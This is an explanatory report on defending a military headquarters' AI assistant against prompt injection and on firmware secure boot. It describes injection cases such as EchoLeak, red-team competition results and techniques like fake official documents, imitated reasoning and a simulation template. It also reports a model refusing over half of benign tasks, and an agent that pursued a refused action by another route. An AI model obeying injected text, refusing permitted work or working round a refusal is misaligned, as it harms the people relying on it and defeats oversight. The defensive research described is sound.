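Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that draws on an organisation's emails and files, had a flaw in 2025 that exposed it to prompt injection. The company Aim Security discovered the flaw and called it EchoLeak. Aim reported it to Microsoft that January, according to Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI.

Reddy and Gujral explain in *EchoLeak* that an outsider could steal data from Microsoft's Copilot by sending one crafted email, without the victim clicking on anything. Once Copilot had read the email, the hostile text could make the model find private information and write it into a web address on the attacker's server. Any program that loaded the address would then send the information to the attacker, because a server's operator can read the addresses requested from it. Microsoft already had a classifier to catch injected instructions and a filter to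 remove suspicious links, but the attack got past both.

SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that Microsoft rated the flaw critical. Microsoft has since fixed it. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* gives the flaw a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 and cites Microsoft as saying that nobody had exploited it in the wild. EchoLeak is therefore evidence that a widely used product was vulnerable, not that anyone used the method to steal data.

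Willison attributes such leaks to the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to hostile text, and a way to send data out. System A has all three, and it can send data out through a tool that the headquarters installed on purpose.

Researchers have since demonstrated similar attacks on other products. According to Marine Corps Times, one researcher hid commands in an online document about horses, and the assistant in OpenAI's Atlas browser followed them when a user asked it to analyse the document. A second researcher found another flaw in Copilot that might have exposed emails. The newspaper also cites Microsoft's annual security report, which says that adversaries are using prompt injection more, but it names no victim. There is much less public evidence of hostile use than of vulnerability. This may be partly because organisations can't report hidden messages they never noticed.

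### A public competition

The best public measurement of how often injection works comes from a competition that Gray Swan, an AI security company, held in late 2025. Its partners included several model developers, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and that 8,648 of those attempts succeeded.

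Each scenario gave the model a half-finished task and gave the participant one place to insert text, such as the body of an email or a comment in a file. In one scenario, a user had asked an assistant to check for urgent emails. The participant controlled a marketing email and had to make the assistant mark a message about a critical deadline as read and omit it from its answer. An attacker might want System A to hide a forward unit's warning in a similar way.

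An attack succeeded only if it caused the harmful action and stayed hidden from the user. Software checked whether the model had taken the action, and a language model graded whether the final answer showed any sign of the attack. Most scenarios used both checks, but seven used only the check on the action and two used only the grader.

Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants found a working attack on Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37, not counting four trial scenarios.

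These rates are lower than the rates of harmful action because of the secrecy requirement. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, nearly twice its headline rate, while Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 did so in 1% to 3%. The harmful-action rates are more relevant to a headquarters if a single message could give away a unit's position, because noticing the message afterwards wouldn't undo the disclosure.

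Participants also had more information than a real attacker normally would. They could read the whole conversation before writing their text, and they knew exactly which action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe the results as an upper bound on how vulnerable the models are in a single turn. I would be careful about treating that bound as a guarantee for buyers, because the rates average the work of beginners and experts, and a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on them. The organisers also did not study attacks that unfold over several exchanges. On the other hand, they asked for the vendors' protective filters to be switched off, and a real product would normally have some.

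Some of the successful texts imitated the model's own reasoning, so that the harmful step looked like a conclusion it had already reached. Others resembled official documents that replaced the existing rules, or promised rewards and threatened penalties. One template, which presented the task as a simulation with a control panel, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models with only small changes of wording.

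Dziemian and colleagues also replayed a selection of successful attacks on every model. Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the others, while attacks that had beaten Alibaba's Qwen3 VL never worked on Opus 4.5. An attacker who doesn't know which model a headquarters uses could therefore develop an attack on the most resistant model available. Attack success rates didn't closely track the models' general ability. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* suggests that such comparisons can help buyers choose between models.

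### What a rate of 0.5% means

If every attempt has the same chance of success, p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

chance = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With p at 0.5%, the chance that at least one of 200 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.995^200, or about 63%. Reaching 95% takes about 600 attempts, or 34 if p is 8.5%, the highest rate in the competition. Someone who can post on a website that System A reads could make 200 attempts in a day.

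Real attempts are not independent, partly because some tasks are much easier to attack than others. Suppose that 19 of a system's 20 tasks are immune and that each attempt on the remaining task has a 10% chance of success. The average rate is still 0.5%, but an attacker who makes 200 attempts on a task chosen at random has only about a 5% chance of succeeding. An attacker who knows which task is weak has a 90% chance of succeeding within 22 attempts.

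In tests reported in *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), the success rate of attacks on one small open model varied by scenario. It was above 70% in seven of the 21 scenarios and zero in three others.

The results of repeated tests on larger models also differ from the formula. The table's figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The figures for the two newer models come from Anthropic's tests, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*.

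| Model | Success in one attempt | Attempts | Expected if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |

The formula overstates the danger in every row, most of all after 100 attempts, when mostly hard scenarios remain unbroken. But dependence between attempts can also help the attacker. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. The 0.5% rate applies to attackers still searching for a text that works. Once they find one, their next attempt is much more likely to succeed.

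Competitors also saw each response immediately and could adjust their wording, whereas an attacker who plants text in a report for System A may never learn what happened. The attacker could practice on a public version of the same commercial model, but the headquarters' fine-tuning and standing instructions might make the real system respond differently. Defenders can also learn from failed attempts if they notice them.

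### Newer competitions and developers' tests

The models in the 2025 competition are no longer the newest. Gray Swan held further rounds up to August 2026, according to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The report also describes a new three-week contest against complete agent products. In October, Gray Swan announced a challenge with $300,000 in prizes.

Gray Swan's public tracker, launched in December 2026, shows that models vary widely in how often attacks on them succeed. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attackers succeeded within 15 attacks 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The rate for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64.7%, according to Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

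Developers publish their own results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 states that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in the card. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 separates direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the rules, from indirect ones. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives success rates of about 0.05% for direct attacks and 3.77% for indirect attacks on the Sol version. System A is mainly exposed to indirect attacks, so a buyer who saw only the direct figure would underestimate the risk by a factor of about 75.

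Training has helped models resist prompt injection. OpenAI built an automated attacker and trained GPT-5.6 on the attacks it found. One technique that imitates the model's reasoning worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. However, OpenAI ran those tests itself, and a model may do worse against techniques it wasn't trained to resist.

The success rate of prompt injection also depends on the setting. VentureBeat reports that an automated attacker succeeded in 7.03% of single attempts on Claude Opus 4.8 in a coding environment, or 2.09% with extra safeguards, and that the model did much worse in a web browser. Neither setting closely resembles a headquarters using a model to summarise reports, so a military buyer needs tests with its own documents and tools.

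Reflection AI warns that a 0% attack success rate in its tests doesn't mean other attacks would fail. It tested open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, with one fixed hostile message in 949 simulated tasks, and the message never worked on Kimi K3. But attackers who could vary their text beat a later version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in most of Gray Swan's tests. Willison (2026) discusses a public challenge in which 6,000 attempts failed, but still advises against using a model where an injection could cause irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might succeed.

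### How much a closed network helps

A closed network, with no connection to the public internet, would have blocked the last step of EchoLeak, because a computer inside it can't contact the attacker's server. A closed network also makes it harder for an attacker to see whether an attempt worked.

A headquarters needs outside information to do its job. Staff bring in allied reports, captured documents, translated news and equipment manuals, any of which can contain hostile text. A scanner at the network boundary that looks for malicious software may let this text through because it looks like ordinary English. Converting documents to plain text makes white lettering visible to a human reader, but the model still receives the words.

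An injected instruction can do damage even if System A has no internet connection. It could make the system send a false message to another unit or omit a warning from a summary. It could also leak information through an approved channel if the headquarters exchanges messages with allies on another network.

Dividing data within a network reduces how much of it one injection can reach. Marine Corps Times reports that the US Army has awarded contracts worth at least $11 million for Ask Sage, a tool that lets users restrict which Army data a model can access. Liav Caspi, a former member of an Israeli military cyberwarfare unit, compared an injection against such a system to a spy confined to one room. His comparison is an informed opinion, not a test result, and it holds only if the data the model can access has little value and the model cannot send messages out.

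A closed network may also end up with a more vulnerable model. It has to run the model on its own machines, which is easiest with open-weight models, and these generally did worse in Gray Swan's tracker. An enemy can download the same weights and test malicious prompts in private until one works. If the network receives updates only every few months, that prompt may keep working long after developers have trained newer models to resist it.

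Allies could also build a model together without connecting their secret archives. In federated learning, each country trains a copy on its own data and shares only the resulting weights, which a coordinator combines. Lee, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Potential Prompt Injection Attacks in Federated Military LLMs and Their Mitigation*, identify four dangers for such models: leaks of secret data, partners who benefit without contributing, disruption of the system, and the spread of misinformation. They propose war games between attacking and defending teams, checks on the shared weights, and joint policies. Their perspective paper includes no experiments, so it doesn't establish how likely these dangers are or how well the remedies work. Checking shared weights could help expose poisoning by a partner, but it can't find a hostile passage in a report the model reads after training.

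## Limiting what an injected instruction can do

A headquarters can't keep every hostile passage out of the reports that System A reads, so it has to limit the harm done by those that get through. Defenders can filter the text, choose a model whose developers trained it to rank instructions by source, or restrict the model's actions with separate software. Clever wording may get past a filter or a trained model, but it doesn't affect a program that only checks whether a recipient is on a list. TEEs don't help here because they don't filter what a model reads.

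### Filters that look for hostile text

Most filters inspect a document before the model receives it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes one that gives a separate model the user's request and the document, and has it delete any hostile instructions. Spotlighting, a lighter method, marks or encodes outside text so that the main model can tell where it came from. Other filters run when the agent asks to use a tool, and check whether the action fits what the user wanted.

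Checking an AI agent's actions can considerably reduce the success rate of attacks. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports tests in which the company Trajectory Labs ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each against programming agents. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time when it had unrestricted access and 5.83% of the time when OpenAI's automatic reviewer checked its actions. Anthropic paid for the tests and sells a competing product, so its comparisons between companies need independent confirmation. The drop for a single model is better evidence that a reviewer helps.

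The main drawback of filtering is false alarms. Equipment manuals and allied orders are full of genuine instructions, and a filter that deletes them could remove text the staff need. Test scores can also make a filter look better than it is. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites a detector that scored perfectly on standard tests but missed 69% of the attacks in another set. Administrators can look for this problem by putting harmless test instructions into incoming reports every week and counting how many the filter catches, since a falling count means the filter is failing.

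### Training a model to rank instructions

Developers can also train a model on conversations with conflicting instructions and reward it for following the higher-ranking source. The developer's standing instructions usually rank highest, followed by the user's request and then anything written in a document.

Peters-Gill and colleagues measured how well models resist injection without outside protection. They adapted AgentDojo, a public benchmark of 97 simulated office, chat, banking and travel tasks, and planted instructions in the material that the agents read. In 949 attempts on each model, the attack succeeded 36.1% of the time against OpenAI's older GPT-4.1 and never against GPT-5.5. Better training probably explains part of the difference, though the two models differ in many other ways. The attack succeeded only 2.1% of the time against Google's small Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, but that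 model may simply have been unable to do what the attacker wanted, since it completed only 28% of the ordinary tasks.

A cautious model may refuse legitimate work. Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 tasks when they contained no attack, perhaps because it associated the benchmark with prompt injection. At a headquarters, System A might similarly decline to summarise genuine reports. A tool request that the officer's question doesn't explain is a more serious sign of failure. Narisetty and colleagues warn that defences that look strong against fixed tests are often weaker against attackers who adapt.

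### Permission rules

Software outside the model can check every tool request against written rules, such as "send messages only to these six addresses". Administrators can add one such system, Progent, to an existing agent without rebuilding the agent. Progent's developers reported that it cut the attack success rate on the AgentDojo benchmark from 39.9% to 1.0%. When Narisetty and colleagues repeated the test with a small open model, the rate fell from 25.8% to 4.2%. Both results support the method, but neither test used military documents or tools.

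Rules that are too tight stop useful work, and staff will then ask for exceptions. Each exception lets an injected instruction do more, so a growing list of them is the clearest sign that this defence is failing. Rules of this kind also don't depend on where the content of a message came from. They would let System A send a sensitive report to an approved address even if a hostile passage had caused the request.

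### CaMeL, step by step

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, addresses that weakness by keeping untrusted text away from the model that chooses actions. It extends a design Simon Willison proposed in 2023. Suppose an officer asks System A to summarise the night's border reports and send the summary to the logistics cell.

1. A planning model receives the officer's request and a description of the tools, but no reports. It writes a short program that fetches the reports, has them summarised and sends the result to the logistics cell.
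2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It fetches the reports and labels each one with its source and the people allowed to read it.
3. A reading model receives the reports and writes the summary. It has no tools, so a hidden order to forward a report can change the words of the summary but can't send anything.
4. The interpreter works out labels for the summary from the labels on the reports.
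5. Before sending the summary, the interpreter checks the recipient and the labels against the headquarters' policy. It then sends the message or blocks it.

The labels in step 4 follow two rules:

sources of the summary = the sources of all the reports combined

permitted readers of the summary = the people allowed to read every one of the reports

If the logistics cell may read only one of two reports, the interpreter blocks any message that would send it a summary of both. A hidden instruction in an allied report can't add a recipient, because the planning model wrote the program before anyone fetched the report.

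Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and that none of the kinds of injection it was built to stop succeeded. CaMeL processed about 2.8 times as much input text as the undefended agent and produced 2.7 times as much output.

The loss of usefulness can be much larger with a weaker planning model. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (*CaMeLoT*, 2026) ran CaMeL on the same 97 tasks with the small Claude Haiku 4.5 and no attacks. It completed 49, and its policies blocked at least 17 harmless tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that most failures came from fixing the plan before seeing any data. An officer who asks System A to "do whatever the brigade's latest order requires" would run into this problem, because the planning model can't write the steps without reading the order. The protection fails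 if staff get round the blocks by copying text into messages by hand, even when the software works as designed.

### When several agents work together

Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that giving every agent its own copy of CaMeL may not protect the group. In their demonstration, a coordinating agent asked a database agent for information about job applicants, then asked a notification agent to send a summary to a colleague. The database contained a hidden instruction to email the information to an outside address. The instruction didn't change the coordinating agent's plan, but the agent pasted the summary into its request to the notification agent. The notification agent treated the whole request as trusted, including the hidden instruction, and its planning model added the email to the outside address.

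Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives each request separate channels for instructions and data. The interpreter keeps anything that came from a tool out of the instruction channel. The table shows how often attacks succeeded in their version of AgentDojo, which divides each task among several agents.

| Model | No outside protection | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
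| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Zero successes in 949 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%. The experimenters also ran CaMeL without any policies on who may receive which data, so the results show only that hostile text couldn't add steps to a plan. On a separate benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, putting CaMeL on each agent lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points.

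System A faces the same risk when it sends a summary to another unit that has its own assistant. The receiving assistant should treat the message as data, even though it comes from a trusted headquarters.

### Proving that a design holds

Formal verification uses mathematics to check every behaviour that a model of a system allows, instead of trying a sample of attacks. CaMeLoT, whose developers include researchers at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, applies it to CaMeL's plans. It turns each plan into a map of possible steps and follows every path before any tool runs. For System A, a rule might be:

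always (message leaves the headquarters ⇒ the system has already requested approval)

If one path breaks the rule, CaMeLoT reports that path and the planning model can try again. Nikolaou and colleagues expressed 22 of CaMeL's 28 AgentDojo policies this way. Most of the others depended on facts known only while the plan runs, such as who can currently open a file. In a simulated security office, CaMeLoT caught all seven unsafe plans and a simplified CaMeL caught one, but the researchers had chosen rules that CaMeL can't easily express. The check confirms that a plan includes an approval step, but it can't ensure that anyone will read the request carefully.

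*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) proves a more general result using Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs. If, at the moment an agent first reads untrusted text, software permanently removes every tool that an injected instruction could use, an injection can't leak anything that the same agent wouldn't have disclosed anyway. If the software removes the tools only after the agent has read the first untrusted report, the model can send a message before it loses them.

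The proof assumes that trusted software fixes the plan in advance, that each injection causes a single tool call, and that the secrets the model holds don't affect when it follows an injection. It covers only leaks, so it doesn't rule out other harmful actions, such as a false order that reveals no secret. The rule also makes the agent less useful, since an agent that loses its message tool can't reply to the report it has just read. As Dongol points out, a system that blocks every request would pass the same test, so a buyer has to measure usefulness separately.

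Buckley and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Conflux*, propose a less drastic rule, under which an agent may take an action only if everyone whose material influenced the action has permission to take it. A member of the public has no authority to send messages for the headquarters, so System A couldn't send one that a public post had influenced. Their proof depends on an accurate record of who wrote each input, and they make no claim about how much useful work the rule would allow. Their AgentDojo runs involved only reading information, so they didn't test the rule on actions such as sending messages.

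Accurate records of who wrote each piece of text are hard to keep at a headquarters. If an allied liaison officer pastes a public post into a report, the system will probably record the officer as the post's author. CaMeL has a similar weakness because it treats the user's request as trusted, and a staff officer may paste hostile text into the request.

### False content and permitted mistakes

None of these designs checks whether a report is true. Suppose an officer asks System A to send a convoy by the northern road if the bridge is down and by the southern road otherwise. The planning model writes both possibilities into the program. An attacker plants a false report that the bridge has collapsed, the reading model repeats the claim, and the interpreter sends the convoy north. Nothing blocks the order, because the recipient is on the list, the logistics cell is allowed to read the report,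 and the program did what the officer asked.

Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering. Hostile text can determine which planned steps the system takes, but it can't add new ones. They also warn that CaMeL's interpreter sometimes fails to record that a value depends on untrusted data in this way.

CaMeL also can't stop an injected instruction from making the reading model leave reports out of a summary, because the omission doesn't change the plan. For a headquarters, such omissions may be more dangerous than a leak, because people act on the summaries.

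CaMeL's labels record which reports a summary is based on, which can help staff check for a second, independent source. A person should decide between courses of action when the wrong one could lead to deaths, because a policy on tools and recipients can't separate true reports from false ones.

### Setting up System A

The headquarters should let the assistant that reads reports write drafts but give it no tool for sending messages. A separate program would send the drafts without using a language model to interpret them. An instruction hidden in a report then could not make the assistant send a message directly. Staff would have to start each transmission themselves, so the headquarters should keep another route for urgent warnings.

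The reading assistant should have only the permissions it needs to do its job. It doesn't need to search personnel files to answer an officer's question about border incidents, and it doesn't need to edit or delete anything in the archive. Administrators should grant access for each task and let it expire, because permissions that nobody removes build up.

The sending program should hold a fixed list of recipients that the assistant can't change. The list is easy to check, but it doesn't control what the recipients receive. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who lets an agent send only summary totals to an auditor. A planted instruction makes the agent copy the raw invoices into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are permitted, and only the file's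 history shows that the auditor isn't permitted to receive its contents. System A therefore needs CaMeL's rule about permitted readers as well as the list.

A person should also have to approve sending anything outside the headquarters, changing the list of recipients, or issuing a message that would move people or supplies. Routine summaries don't need approval if they are for staff who are already allowed to read all the underlying reports. Requiring approval for everything would be less safe, because it would train people to click "approve" without checking.

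### What human approval is worth

In the largest test of human approval, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers to work with its programming agent, Claude Code. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced one routine permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers refused only six that the classifier missed.

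Anthropic used these results to justify replacing most approval requests with the classifier, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in an artificial environment, where a mistake couldn't damage their own projects. But a tired officer on a night shift may not do much better. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that failures of user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported incidents with agents. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking.

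Better information helps people decide which requests to approve. Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers make a total of 960 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests. Each volunteer used one of four approval screens.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
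| Those details, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The gain from arranging those facts better could be due to chance, since the adjusted difference was 7.9 percentage points, with a plausible range from a 19.7-point improvement to a 3.8-point worsening. Even with the best screen, volunteers approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. Real attacks would make up far fewer than half of requests, and people tend to look less carefully for things they seldom see. Carefully reviewing 200 requests at 33 seconds each would also take an operator nearly two hours of a shift.

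Military evidence is more encouraging, but it concerns a different task. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) asked 236 West Point cadets to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile within 7 or 10 seconds, then showed them advice that was sometimes wrong. On the easier rounds, where participants could check the AI's advice against the picture, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for members of the public of similar age and education. For wrong advice alone, the estimates were 8.3% and 18.2% after adjusting for other differences. But cadets failed to follow correct advice in 44.4% of trials, about the same as the public.

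The cadets made their own identification before they saw the advice, and they made only ten decisions. Anthropic's testers faced a long run of harmless requests and had no answer of their own to compare with the dangerous one. An approval screen for System A could follow the cadets' procedure by asking the officer to enter the intended recipient and purpose before showing the draft. This is a reasonable inference from the two studies, but nobody has tested it at a headquarters.

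Time pressure may make mistakes worse as well as more common. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), pathologists using AI to examine tissue samples replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one in 38 of 560 cases. Their average error in such cases rose from 19.4 to 27.8 percentage points under time pressure, although it had no statistically significant effect on performance overall.

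Expertise does not reliably protect users either. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people worked with compromised agents, and only 8.6% noticed anything wrong. Technical experts were sometimes easier to deceive because they trusted the agent's process and paid less attention to its output. The warnings that worked best interrupted the user and were quick to verify.

The headquarters should therefore let software block forbidden actions first, and ask a person only about the few other actions that need approval. An agent needs to ask for approval less often if it works in a sandbox, a closed-off area where it can't affect anything outside. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that sandboxing reduced Claude Code's approval requests by 84%. Staff could also approve a whole plan instead of each step. Claude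 Code's users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual requests, which suggests that they read plans more closely, though they may reject many plans for reasons unrelated to security.

Each approval should cover one exact message to one recipient. Dongol shows that if an officer approves only the use of the message tool, an injected instruction can make the agent use up that approval on a different message before the intended reply goes out. A refusal should also stop the agent from trying another way to do the same thing. One software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several requests, but the agent carried on with a different approach.

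The headquarters can use Anthropic's method to check whether approval still works, occasionally inserting a dangerous-looking request that the software will never carry out. If officers approve most of these, the headquarters should send them fewer requests or stop counting approval as a defence.

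## Secure boot: starting only approved software and models

The permission rules, recipient lists and filters that limit System A are programs on a server. An intruder who replaces the software that starts before them can switch them off without writing a hostile report. Secure boot makes this harder because each program checks the next one before running it.

### From power-on to the operating system

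When a server starts, the processor first runs code that no earlier program could have checked. This code and the hardware that holds it are the root of trust, which every later check depends on. On many servers, the manufacturer also burns the hash of a public key into the hardware. The processor uses that key to check the firmware, the motherboard software that gets the memory, disks and other parts working. Binarly (2025), a firmware security company, points out that the hash is hard to change once set. If the matching private key leaks, the repair may require new hardware.

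Most PCs and servers then follow UEFI, a shared standard for firmware. Its form of secure boot, written with capitals as Secure Boot, relies on certificates, which are files that contain a public key, its owner's name and an expiry date. The NSA's *Guidance for Managing UEFI Secure Boot* (2025) describes four stores:

- The allow list holds certificates and hashes for software that may run.
- The deny list holds certificates and hashes for software that must not run.
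- The key exchange keys authorise changes to both lists.
- The platform key authorises changes to the key exchange keys. Each machine has only one.

The firmware checks the deny list first and blocks any program that matches it, even if the program also matches the allow list. It also blocks programs that appear on neither list. The firmware then hands control to the boot loader, a small program that finds and loads the operating system's core (the kernel).

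| Step | What does the checking | Against which key or list | If the check fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | Processor | Manufacturer's key, fixed in hardware | The machine shuts down or carries on, depending on the manufacturer's settings |
| Drivers for disks, graphics and network cards | Firmware | Deny list, then allow list | The driver doesn't run, and the machine may start without that part |
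| Boot loader | Firmware | Deny list, then allow list | The machine tries another disk or stops |
| Kernel | Boot loader | The same lists, or a separate list for Linux | The operating system doesn't start |
| AI application, weights and settings | Usually nothing | None | No check takes place |

Firmware can also skip some of these checks to start the machine faster. The NSA notes that in a fast mode it may not check drivers that haven't changed or that are used often. System A's servers seldom restart, so the headquarters loses little time by choosing the slower, full check.

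### Old software with a valid signature

A program's signature stays valid after someone finds a flaw in the program. If a company fixes its boot loader, an attacker who controls the machine can reinstall the old version, and the firmware will accept it. Defenders have to revoke the old version by adding its hash, or the certificate that signed it, to the deny list.

BlackLotus, which came to light in 2023, is a bootkit, a type of malware that loads before the operating system and can hide from antivirus software. It exploited a flaw in the Windows boot loader that Microsoft had already fixed. According to the NSA's *BlackLotus Mitigation Guide*, Microsoft hadn't revoked the unfixed versions, so Secure Boot still accepted them. Secure Boot still showed as active on infected machines.

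Revocation was slow partly because there were so many vulnerable boot loaders that their hashes wouldn't fit in the deny list's memory on many machines. Microsoft later offered a broader remedy, which blocks the 2011 certificate used to sign all earlier Windows boot loaders. Microsoft's *How to manage the Windows Boot Manager revocations for Secure Boot changes* (2023), which the company has kept updating, warns that administrators can't undo the block while Secure Boot stays on, even by reformatting the disk. Old recovery drives may stop working, and some machines may not start. The block is therefore off by default, and by the summer of 2026 Microsoft still hadn't set a date for making it compulsory.

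Machines may still accept the old boot loaders even after an administrator has installed every update, so auditors should check the deny list itself. Microsoft advises trying the change on one machine of each type before applying it widely, and a headquarters should make new recovery drives first. An attacker needs administrator rights or physical access to use BlackLotus, so it mainly helps intruders who are already inside to stay there.

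The same problem came up again in 2026, when the security company ESET found 11 old "shims", small boot loaders that Microsoft signs so that Linux and other software can start on ordinary PCs (ESET, 2026). All had flaws that were publicly known, some for a decade. ESET reported the shims in February and says that Microsoft revoked them on 9 June. Any machine that trusted the relevant Microsoft certificate was vulnerable, whichever operating system it ran. A shorter allow list would limit this exposure. The NSA says that some Linux systems drop the Windows certificate, but few can drop the one that signs the Linux shim.

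A minimum version number deals with old software more neatly:

run the program only if its version number ≥ the minimum stored in the firmware

When Microsoft fixes a serious flaw in the Windows boot loader, it can use the same update to raise the number in the boot loader and the minimum in the firmware. An older copy then checks its number against the new minimum and doesn't run. Copies from before Microsoft added this feature don't make this check, so the old certificate also has to go on the deny list.

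### PKfail and the leaked test key

Whoever holds the private half of the platform key can approve new key exchange keys and use those to change the allow list, making the machine accept any boot loader. In 2024 Binarly disclosed that manufacturers had been shipping machines with a test key as the platform key. One version of the test key was labelled "DO NOT TRUST - AMI Test PK", after the firmware supplier AMI. Security Boulevard's *PKfail* (2024) reports 813 affected products.

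The suppliers meant device makers to replace the test key, but Binarly found that makers often didn't, and that different makers shared the same key. According to an account quoted in *Compromising the Secure Boot Process* (Schneier, 2024), someone had put the private half of the key in a public code repository, in a file protected by a four-character password, and the leak went largely unnoticed until January 2023.

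On an affected machine, Secure Boot would have been on and every signature would have verified. A buyer could have found the problem only by reading the name on the platform key. The NSA now lists test certificates among the signs of a bad configuration. It also mentions that some especially sensitive devices have their own platform key, so that one leak can't affect a whole product line. Someone must then sign key changes for each machine separately, which is manageable for System A's few servers but much more work for several hundred drones.

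### Replacing Microsoft's certificates in 2026

The Microsoft certificates that most machines have carried since 2011 expired in 2026. The one that authorises changes to the allow and deny lists expired on 24 June, the one for other companies' boot software on 27 June, and the one for the Windows boot loader on 19 October. Microsoft has been replacing them with certificates issued in 2023.

Machines without the new certificates still start, but they stop receiving fixes for the early part of start-up, including additions to the deny list, according to Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026). ESET warned that Secure Boot goes on accepting boot loaders signed with an expired certificate until someone explicitly revokes them (The Hacker News, 2026). A machine without the new certificates therefore keeps accepting the boot loaders it accepted before, and normal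 updates can't block any that are later found to be dangerous.

The certificate replacement was still under way in November 2026, according to @IT's *Outlookのゼロデイ修正に注意* (2026), a Japanese account of that month's Windows updates. PCs mostly get the new certificates automatically, but servers don't, so Microsoft (2026) tells administrators to start the update manually on any Windows server that didn't come with them. Gomes (2026), in *Bookmark the Secure Boot playbook for Windows Server*, notes that server models certified for Windows Server 2025 already have them. Linux servers usually depend on Microsoft's certificates too, through the shim.

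Isolated networks are likely to be among the last to finish installing the new certificates. According to Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions about the Secure Boot update process*, an organisation's own staff must manage the update if its machines don't share diagnostic data with the company, and machines on a classified network don't. Microsoft (2026) confirmed in answer to an administrator's question that the new certificates can still be installed after the old ones expire, so a spare server that has spent the year in a warehouse can still be updated.

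The NSA's guidance dates from December 2025 and covers this transition. Its intended readers include the Pentagon and its contractors, so unlike most of the evidence on AI attacks it needs little adjustment for military use. It recommends testing new machines on arrival. For one of System A's servers, the test would include these checks:

- Secure Boot is on and enforcing its rules, and hasn't been left in a setup or audit mode.
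- The platform key comes from the server's manufacturer and isn't a test key.
- The other certificates come from named companies and are in the right stores, and the 2023 versions are present.
- The compatibility mode for older start-up software is off.

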